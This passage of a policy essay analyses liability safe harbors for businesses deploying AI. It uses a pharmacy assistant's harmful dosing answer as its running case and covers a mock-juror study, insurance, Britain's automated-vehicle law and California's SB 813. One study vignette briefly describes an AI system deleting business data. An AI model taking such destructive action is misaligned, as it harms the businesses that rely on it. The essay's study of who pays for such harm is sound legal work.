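The Trump administration's emphasis on AI liability has changed over time. In March, the White House published a framework for legislation recommending that states not hold developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*). It also urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability rules (The Fulcrum). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would not be a liability shield for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). Former White House AI czar David Sacks shares Bessent's preference for lawsuits over new rules. President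 Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

These positions are compatible, since the March recommendation concerned people who misuse a model and Bessent was talking about what its maker builds. But if deployers also had a safe harbor, the March recommendation would leave some victims with too little recourse. If a criminal used a shop's assistant to defraud someone, the victim could sue only the criminal. The developer would be protected because a third party broke the law, and the shop because it had followed the developer's specification.

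Senator Hawley wants AI companies to be liable for "whatever bad stuff their bots do", according to a September post that Marcus (2026) quotes with approval in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, objects to people who use liability as an argument against regulation, including the investor Joe Lonsdale. Barnes & Thornburg explains that Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm* reports that some state legislators propose joint liability for developers and deployers, while others propose safe harbors for companies that follow recognized risk-management practices.

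Doctors have made the clearest demand for a deployer's shield. In November the American Medical Association (AMA) called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). The AMA still wants others to be liable, and its framework gives physicians, developers and health care organizations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA also objects to indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

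Legal researchers are less sure that developers would end up paying. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. The pharmacy's customer would then have to prove that the developer was careless, which is harder than proving that the chain ignored complaints. Anat Lior of Drexel University thinks leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. A full shield would rule out that share for any deployer that followed the guide.

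Kahn suggests that strict liability for developers might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that had to pay for every pharmacy's accidents might prefer to deploy the assistant itself, so that it could control the staffing and read the complaints.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that people who never chose the product are in the weakest position. An unhappy customer can at least take her business to another pharmacy. If she had asked on her father's behalf, he would have had no such leverage, so a lawsuit would be his main way to get either company's attention.

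### What mock jurors did when a party dropped out

If a safe harbor removes the deployer from a case, jurors may have to divide the fault among whoever is left. The mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues tested something similar by removing the AI system instead.

The researchers recruited 199 participants online, and each judged two of four stories. In one, criminals cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and faked a kidnapping. In another, a man with kidney problems followed a weight-loss plan that a friend got from a chatbot. The third involved a leaked manuscript, and the fourth involved an AI system that deleted business data.

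Participants first assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Finally, the researchers explained how the law would turn those percentages into money, showed the results on a live calculator, and asked participants to divide the fault a third time.

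The second step matters most for a safe harbor. Participants had blamed the AI system in 97 of the usable answers. In 71 answers, they moved some of this blame to the victim, the user or both, and the victim's share rose in 40 of those. The victim and the user would have been no worse off if participants had added the AI system's entire share to the deployer's.

Part of this is arithmetic, because removing one share and scaling up the rest raises every remaining percentage. After the researchers allowed for that, blame still moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers. One participant first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25 percent and the user's to 45, while the deployer's fell to 30.

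Immunity for the deployer could defeat a claim against the developer by raising the injured person's share of the fault. In many states, claimants recover nothing if their own share reaches about half. Suppose jurors would have assigned 35 percent of the fault to the pharmacy's customer, 25 percent to the developer and 40 percent to the chain. She would have recovered 65 percent of her loss. If state law required jurors to leave out the immune chain and they kept the other two shares in proportion, her share would rise to 58 percent and she would recover nothing, even from a solvent developer.

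Few participants who knew this nudged the numbers in her favor, although jurors might be expected to. Those who learned about a rule with a sharp cutoff crossed it in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only about rules without one. Across all four cutoff rules, the explanation made an outcome that favored the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (range 0.3 to 7.6), but no single rule had a clear effect.

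A few of those who crossed a threshold landed just past it. One cut the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to preserve the claim, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10 to 51 percent by assuming a promise that was not in the story. None of those who explained their change acknowledged the rule or its effect on the payout. A legislature therefore shouldn't count on jurors to close the compensation gap by assigning more fault to the developer.

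The evidence is indirect. The participants didn't deliberate, and people may treat an immune pharmacy differently from a machine that can't be sued at all. The study also didn't separate developers from deployers, because the two can settle their shares by contract. That is reasonable when both are liable, but an injured person can't recover damages from an immune deployer.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, so that a victim isn't limited to suing a user who has no money. A safe harbor for deployers would do roughly the opposite, because the deployer is often the party that can pay.

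### Why the chain's insurance wouldn't help

Liability insurance covers what the policyholder legally owes. If the deployer is immune, its insurer owes the injured person nothing, though it may pay for a lawyer to establish the immunity.

A pharmacy chain that isn't immune can't assume that its insurance covers claims over its AI assistant's answers. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and management liability that applies to almost any use of AI. A pharmacy could renew what looked like the same policy and find that it no longer covered those claims.

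Specialist firms have begun to sell the missing cover. Armilla offers policies through the Lloyd's of London market for losses from AI that performs worse than expected, and bases them on its own assessment of the system. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance for AI agents to an audit against a standard it helped to create. No insurer seems to have published terms that make cover depend on following a model developer's documents. Insurers have to pay when a system fails, so these firms' use of their own tests suggests that they don't consider following those documents enough evidence that a system is reliable.

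### Paying the victim first

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) sorts the options into liability (the stick), immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits (the carrot), and compensation that doesn't depend on fault (the net). Britain's rules for self-driving cars combine no-fault compensation with liability.

Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, in force since April 2021, the insurer is liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. A pedestrian hit by such a car can claim from its insurer without showing that the owner was careless or the software defective. The insurer can reduce the payment if the pedestrian was partly to blame, as in an ordinary British accident claim.

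The insurer then has a statutory right to recover from anyone else who was liable for the accident, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2018) explains. That can include the makers of the vehicle and its software, according to Clyde & Co's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018). The insurer has lawyers and experts, and it can wait years for a result while the pedestrian already has her money. The insurer's claim also depends on what the manufacturer owed the pedestrian, so a liability cap in the owner's purchase contract shouldn't limit that claim.

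Section 4 of the Act allows a policy to exclude the insured person's own injuries if the accident resulted directly from prohibited software changes, or from failing to install an update that the person knew, or should have known, was critical for safety. If the car hit the pedestrian because its owner had ignored such an update, the insurer would still have to pay her, but could then recover the money from the owner as far as the policy allowed.

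Under section 3, the insurer also owes the person in charge nothing if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it wasn't appropriate.

Britain deals with criminal liability separately. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge generally commits no offense if the car drives illegally while the system is in control, for example by speeding or running a red light. That person must still take over when the car properly signals them to, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. This immunity from prosecution does not reduce the pedestrian's claim for compensation, and the 2018 Act expressly preserves other people's civil liability.

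An equivalent law for the pharmacy would require any business that uses AI to give dosing advice to carry insurance that pays injured customers directly. The insurer would pay the woman in hospital and then try to recover the money from the developer, the chain or both. She would still have to prove that the assistant's answer caused her liver damage, which is harder than proving that a car hit someone. Britain was also able to build its scheme on motor insurance, which was already compulsory. Shops don't have to insure their chatbots, and some insurers are trying to avoid the risk altogether. The British scheme has little record of claims, because the official list of self-driving vehicles was still empty in 2025.

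## How could a safe harbor be drafted to avoid these problems?

A legislature could avoid most of these problems with a rebuttable presumption of care. The presumption would cover only the dangers addressed in an independently reviewed guide, and it would apply only if the developer agreed to pay for the harm that remains. This shield would be much narrower than full immunity. California's SB 813, a bill on the independent certification of AI systems, began in 2025 with near-total immunity for everyone involved, but the legislature narrowed that immunity and then removed it before the bill became law in September 2026.

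### Which documents count, and who checks them

A safe harbor should require the developer to designate one dated guide for each use, such as answering questions about medicines, and to keep every version public. If the guide conflicted with another of the developer's documents, the stricter instruction would apply. The drawback is that developers might designate guides for only a few uses. The simplest alternative, protecting a deployer that followed anything the developer had published, would be cheap to run, but nobody would have checked the documents, and a deployer could pick a lenient guide over a strict usage policy.

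The statute would also have to define how a guide qualifies. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that SB 813 gives "identified" standards weight in court without specifying who identifies them or how a court should decide which one applies.

Choosing a reviewer is harder. TechNet, another trade group, wanted California to rely on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. These bodies have the experts, but they write standards for whole industries and would be slow to check one model's guide. A state pharmacy board knows about painkillers but probably not about language models. Private reviewers could work faster. Under SB 813, they may charge the companies they assess a market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but a reviewer that rejected too many guides could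 still lose business.

There may also be too few competent reviewers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes business groups that called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Those groups were opposing another auditing bill, but the committee also thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards.

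### Certification instead of a guide

Some proposals protect companies whose systems an independent body has certified, whether or not anyone followed a guide. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that a government commission license several competing private certifiers. Each certifier would publish safety and security standards and, once a year, audit the developers that opted in. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. When he wrote the paper, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a policy organization that promotes this approach.

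If a certifier was negligent, the commission could revoke its license, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. It might work for large AI companies, which can monitor each other. But if the protection extended to deployers, a two-branch pharmacy could lose it because of an accident at a company it had never heard of.

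Ball compares AI developers to telephone and electricity companies, which aren't liable for their customers' crimes. Ball's plan wouldn't protect deployers. One of Ball's examples is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on Anthropic's model. If a business deployed Manus and someone was hurt, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, whatever its share of the blame. Certification would protect Anthropic if the harm came from misuse, but it wouldn't protect the business. In the pharmacy case, neither the developer nor the pharmacy chain would be protected, because the customer asked an honest question and the chain used the model as directed.

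Ball's plan remains a proposal. Fathom later sponsored State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, whose first version protected far more people than Ball's plan would. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have shielded developers, deployers and end users from claims for injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. In the committee's example, a company puts certified self-driving software into its fleet despite noticing serious safety problems. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

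Business groups and consumer advocates opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already take a good standard into account, and that people shouldn't lose their rights because a certifier had set a bad one. The committee worried that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards. It also noted that Fathom considered itself one of the few organizations likely to qualify as certifiers.

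McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption of due care for developers only, which left deployers without protection. The appropriations committee then held the bill, according to The Dispatch, which asked whether private regulators might bring "another 2008". In Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said the bill would return with a different type of legal protection. By January 2026, the list of provisions no longer included the presumption.

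Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on September 9, 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating verification organizations. No company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from developing, modifying or using AI, an audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The word "using" covers deployers, so the pharmacy chain could offer such an audit as evidence of care. The Business Software Alliance expects companies to buy audits defensively for this reason.

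The Ohio General Assembly's pending *H. B. No. 628* would create a presumption against liability for injuries from a certified system, which both developers and deployers could use. BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as referral to committee on February 4, 2026.

Under a certification scheme, companies might also commission audits mainly to escape liability, which one commenter quoted by NTIA called "liability-washing". *Liability for misuse of models*, an essay on Ball's plan, objects that a lax certifier would risk only its future income. It proposes requiring certifiers to put up money in advance, which could also be used to compensate victims.

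Legislatures can require audits without offering a liability shield in return. Illinois's SB 315, which Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists as enacted, requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year.

### Which harms and deployers to cover

The Ohio bill usefully limits its presumption to injuries arising from risks that the certifier was licensed to check and did check. A safe harbor built on a guide could have the same kind of limit, protecting deployers only against claims about dangers the guide addresses. Leaving a danger out of the guide would then protect no one, so deployers would have a reason to ask for fuller guides.

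A developer might list a danger as broad as "inaccurate answers" and claim to have covered everything. The reviewer should insist on a more specific description, such as "wrong total doses when two medicines contain the same drug".

Protection should also be limited to claims about the kinds of harm that the certifier or guide addresses. Ball limits the shield to tort claims because the certifiers would concentrate on physical injury and property loss. If certifiers also checked for bias, Ball would add protection from civil rights claims. By the same logic, a guide that covers only medication errors shouldn't protect the chain from a discrimination claim.

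A legislature could limit the shield to low-risk uses, such as a furniture shop's assistant. The shield would then not cover the worst injuries, but people seldom sue over the small losses that such uses cause, so it would be worth little. Limiting it to small businesses would help those least able to test a model. But a customer's liver injury is just as serious when the pharmacy is small, and a small pharmacy is less likely to be able to pay for it without insurance.

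### Presumption or immunity

Immunity is worth more to a deployer than a presumption because a judge can end the case early. With a presumption, the deployer may still face a trial, with an extra argument about whether it followed the specification. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) includes a fiscal estimate that a presumption could make court proceedings more complex, and that each eight-hour court day costs about $10,500. But a presumption lets the injured person show that the specification wasn't good enough.

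The harder a presumption is to rebut, the more it helps the defendant. In a negligence case, the claimant already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so a presumption that is easy to rebut changes very little. The presumption in the 2025 amendment to SB 813 was easy to rebut, because any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it could overcome it.

The Ohio bill goes to the other extreme. It would require the claimant to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant did something on a list, such as acting recklessly or misleading the certifier, and that this caused the injury. Ordinary carelessness isn't on the list, so a merely careless pharmacy would be nearly immune.

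A middle version would require the claimant to name a specific precaution that a reasonable deployer would have added, and to prove it would probably have prevented the injury. Jurors couldn't infer carelessness from the accident alone. That would give a careful deployer some real protection, but the pharmacy's customer could still argue that a pharmacist should have read the answer.

### Exceptions

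An exception for the deployer's own negligence would defeat the purpose of the presumption, which is to rebut negligence claims. But the presumption wouldn't cover carelessness in matters outside the guide. For example, it wouldn't apply if the chain's staff loaded out-of-date leaflets and the guide didn't cover keeping them current.

An exception for known dangers is easy to justify, but on its own it rewards deployers for not looking for them. The Senate Judiciary Committee criticized the first version of SB 813 for giving deployers a reason not to examine a certified system too closely. A complaint should therefore count as the deployer's knowledge, even if the employee who received it told nobody, as long as it was clear enough to alert a reasonable person. For example, "it told me to take twice the dose on the packet" would qualify, but "your chatbot is useless" wouldn't.

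The exception for obvious dangers could follow the rule for builders and apply if a competent business of the same kind would have seen the danger. Jurors who have just heard about a damaged liver may think, in hindsight, that any danger was obvious. A statute could reduce this risk by applying the exception only if it was plain *before the accident* that following the guide wasn't enough.

### Updates

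If a deployer's protection depends on following new instructions, the developer should have to send them directly to the deployer, because a small pharmacy won't check a web page every day for updates. A legislature might give deployers seven days to act on urgent safety warnings and 90 days to make routine changes. A deployer that couldn't make an urgent change in time could keep its protection by suspending the affected use, such as answering questions about doses.

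Developers might label every update urgent to shift the blame to their customers, so the reviewer should be able to change the label. A deployer also shouldn't lose its protection for having followed new requirements before the state rejected them. Under the Ohio bill, for example, a certifier could put new requirements into effect as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to reject them.

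### Should the developer have to accept liability?

A guide could qualify for the safe harbor only if the developer agreed in writing to pay for injuries that occur when deployers follow it, even if the developer was not careless. Given the earlier cost figures, the developer would then have a reason to document useful precautions. Injured people could also recover compensation when the deployer is protected and the developer did nothing wrong. The law would have to stop the developer from shifting these payments back to the deployer by contract.

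The main objection is that developers could refuse, and small developers might have to, leaving their customers without a safe harbor. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, responds to a related argument from the law fellow Kevin Frazier that differing state liability rules would disadvantage smaller developers. Still, if a developer won't stand behind its own guide for questions about medicines, a pharmacy probably shouldn't rely on it either.

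A promise to pay is worth little if the developer is bankrupt, so the statute should also require insurance. *Liability for misuse of models* argues that insurers would examine a developer's tests skeptically, because they would have to pay for mistakes. Some developers may not be able to buy enough cover, because many insurers are trying to exclude AI. Fewer guides would then qualify, especially for dangerous uses.

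### Four designs in the pharmacy case

These choices can be combined into four complete designs:

- *Evidence only.* The court may consider compliance with the guide, but the deployer gets no special protection. This is roughly what SB 813 now does for audits.
- *Presumption of care.* The claimant must prove that the deployer omitted a specific reasonable precaution. The presumption covers only dangers in the guide and has the exceptions described above. To isolate its effect, the table leaves out the requirement that the developer accept liability.
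- *Substitution.* The court dismisses a compliant deployer, and the developer pays for the harm whether or not anyone was careless. If the developer can't pay, the deployer takes its place, much as under the AI LEAD Act.
- *Certification immunity.* Both companies are immune if an independent body has certified the assistant, unless the misconduct was intentional. This follows the first version of SB 813.

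The chain has followed the guide in every case. In the first column, the guide doesn't mention medicines that contain the same drug, nobody has complained, and the developer can pay. The second column differs only in that three customers had told the chain's staff about wrong totals and the staff did nothing.

In the insolvency column, the chain had a better guide. Its instructions were to have a pharmacist review every answer that the developer's filter flagged for a risky total. The chain did so, but the filter missed this answer. Nobody had complained, and the developer has no money or insurance.

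| Design | Guide silent about the danger | Chain had received complaints | Developer insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | She can sue both, and compliance helps the chain a little | She can sue both, and the complaints are strong evidence against the chain | She can collect only from the chain, if she proves it was careless |
| Presumption of care | The same, because the presumption does not apply | The same, because the presumption does not apply | She probably collects nothing |
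| Substitution | The developer pays, and the chain is dismissed | The developer pays, and the chain is dismissed | The chain pays, even if it was careful |
| Certification immunity | She collects nothing | She collects nothing, unless the chain's misconduct was intentional | She collects nothing |

The presumption doesn't help a chain that followed its guide exactly if the guide contained no precaution against the danger. Following such a guide is no reason to presume that the chain guarded against that danger. The customer still has to prove negligence in the ordinary way.

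The presumption leaves her worst off when the chain was careful and the developer is insolvent. She can argue that the chain should have taken a further precaution, such as having a pharmacist review every answer about a dose, but the chain can reply that it was sensible to follow a guide written for this danger. She might lose under the evidence-only design too, because a careful chain isn't negligent. If the law had required proof of the developer's insurance before the guide could qualify, the insurer would pay her.

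Under substitution, the developer pays her in full whether or not anyone had complained. The chain pays nothing, even though it ignored three complaints that ought to count against it. A legislature could fix this without delaying her payment by letting the developer recover part of the money from a deployer that ignored complaints.

Insolvency has the opposite effect under substitution, because it leaves a careful chain worse off than it would be with no safe harbor. Without the safe harbor, the chain would have had a good defense to a negligence claim, but now it has to pay what the developer owed regardless of fault. The legislature could make the chain liable only for its own carelessness, but then the customer might collect nothing. Compulsory insurance for the developer would also avoid that choice.

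Under certification immunity, the developer would owe her nothing, even if it could pay. The complaints probably wouldn't help her either, since ignoring a warning is careless and perhaps reckless but seldom intentional misconduct.

### Illustrative wording

The following text is only an illustration of how a legislature might write the presumption and its exceptions:

A statute could require courts to presume that a deployer took reasonable care against a danger if the deployer proves that it was using the AI system for a purpose listed in a qualifying guide and was following the guide's instructions on that danger. The claimant could rebut the presumption by proving that a reasonable deployer would have taken a specific further precaution, and that the precaution would probably have prevented the injury. The presumption would not apply if, before the injury, (a) the deployer knew, or a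 competent business of the same kind would plainly have seen, that following the guide was not enough; (b) the deployer's staff had received a complaint that would have alerted a reasonable person to the danger, and the deployer had time to respond but did not; or (c) the deployer had missed the deadline for an update on that danger and had not suspended the affected use. A guide would qualify only if an independent reviewer had approved it for that purpose and the developer had accepted liability, with proof of insurance, for injuries that occur when deployers follow it.

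Under paragraph (1), the deployer has to prove compliance only with the instructions on the danger that caused the injury. The chain would therefore keep its protection over a wrong dose despite a misplaced notice about talking to a machine, but it would lose that protection if it deleted the logs it needed as proof.

Paragraph (2)(b) will probably cause the most argument, because it doesn't define how much time a deployer has to respond. A fixed period would be more predictable, but two days may be too long if the assistant is recommending a dangerous dose and too short if a customer has reported a minor error in a delivery date.
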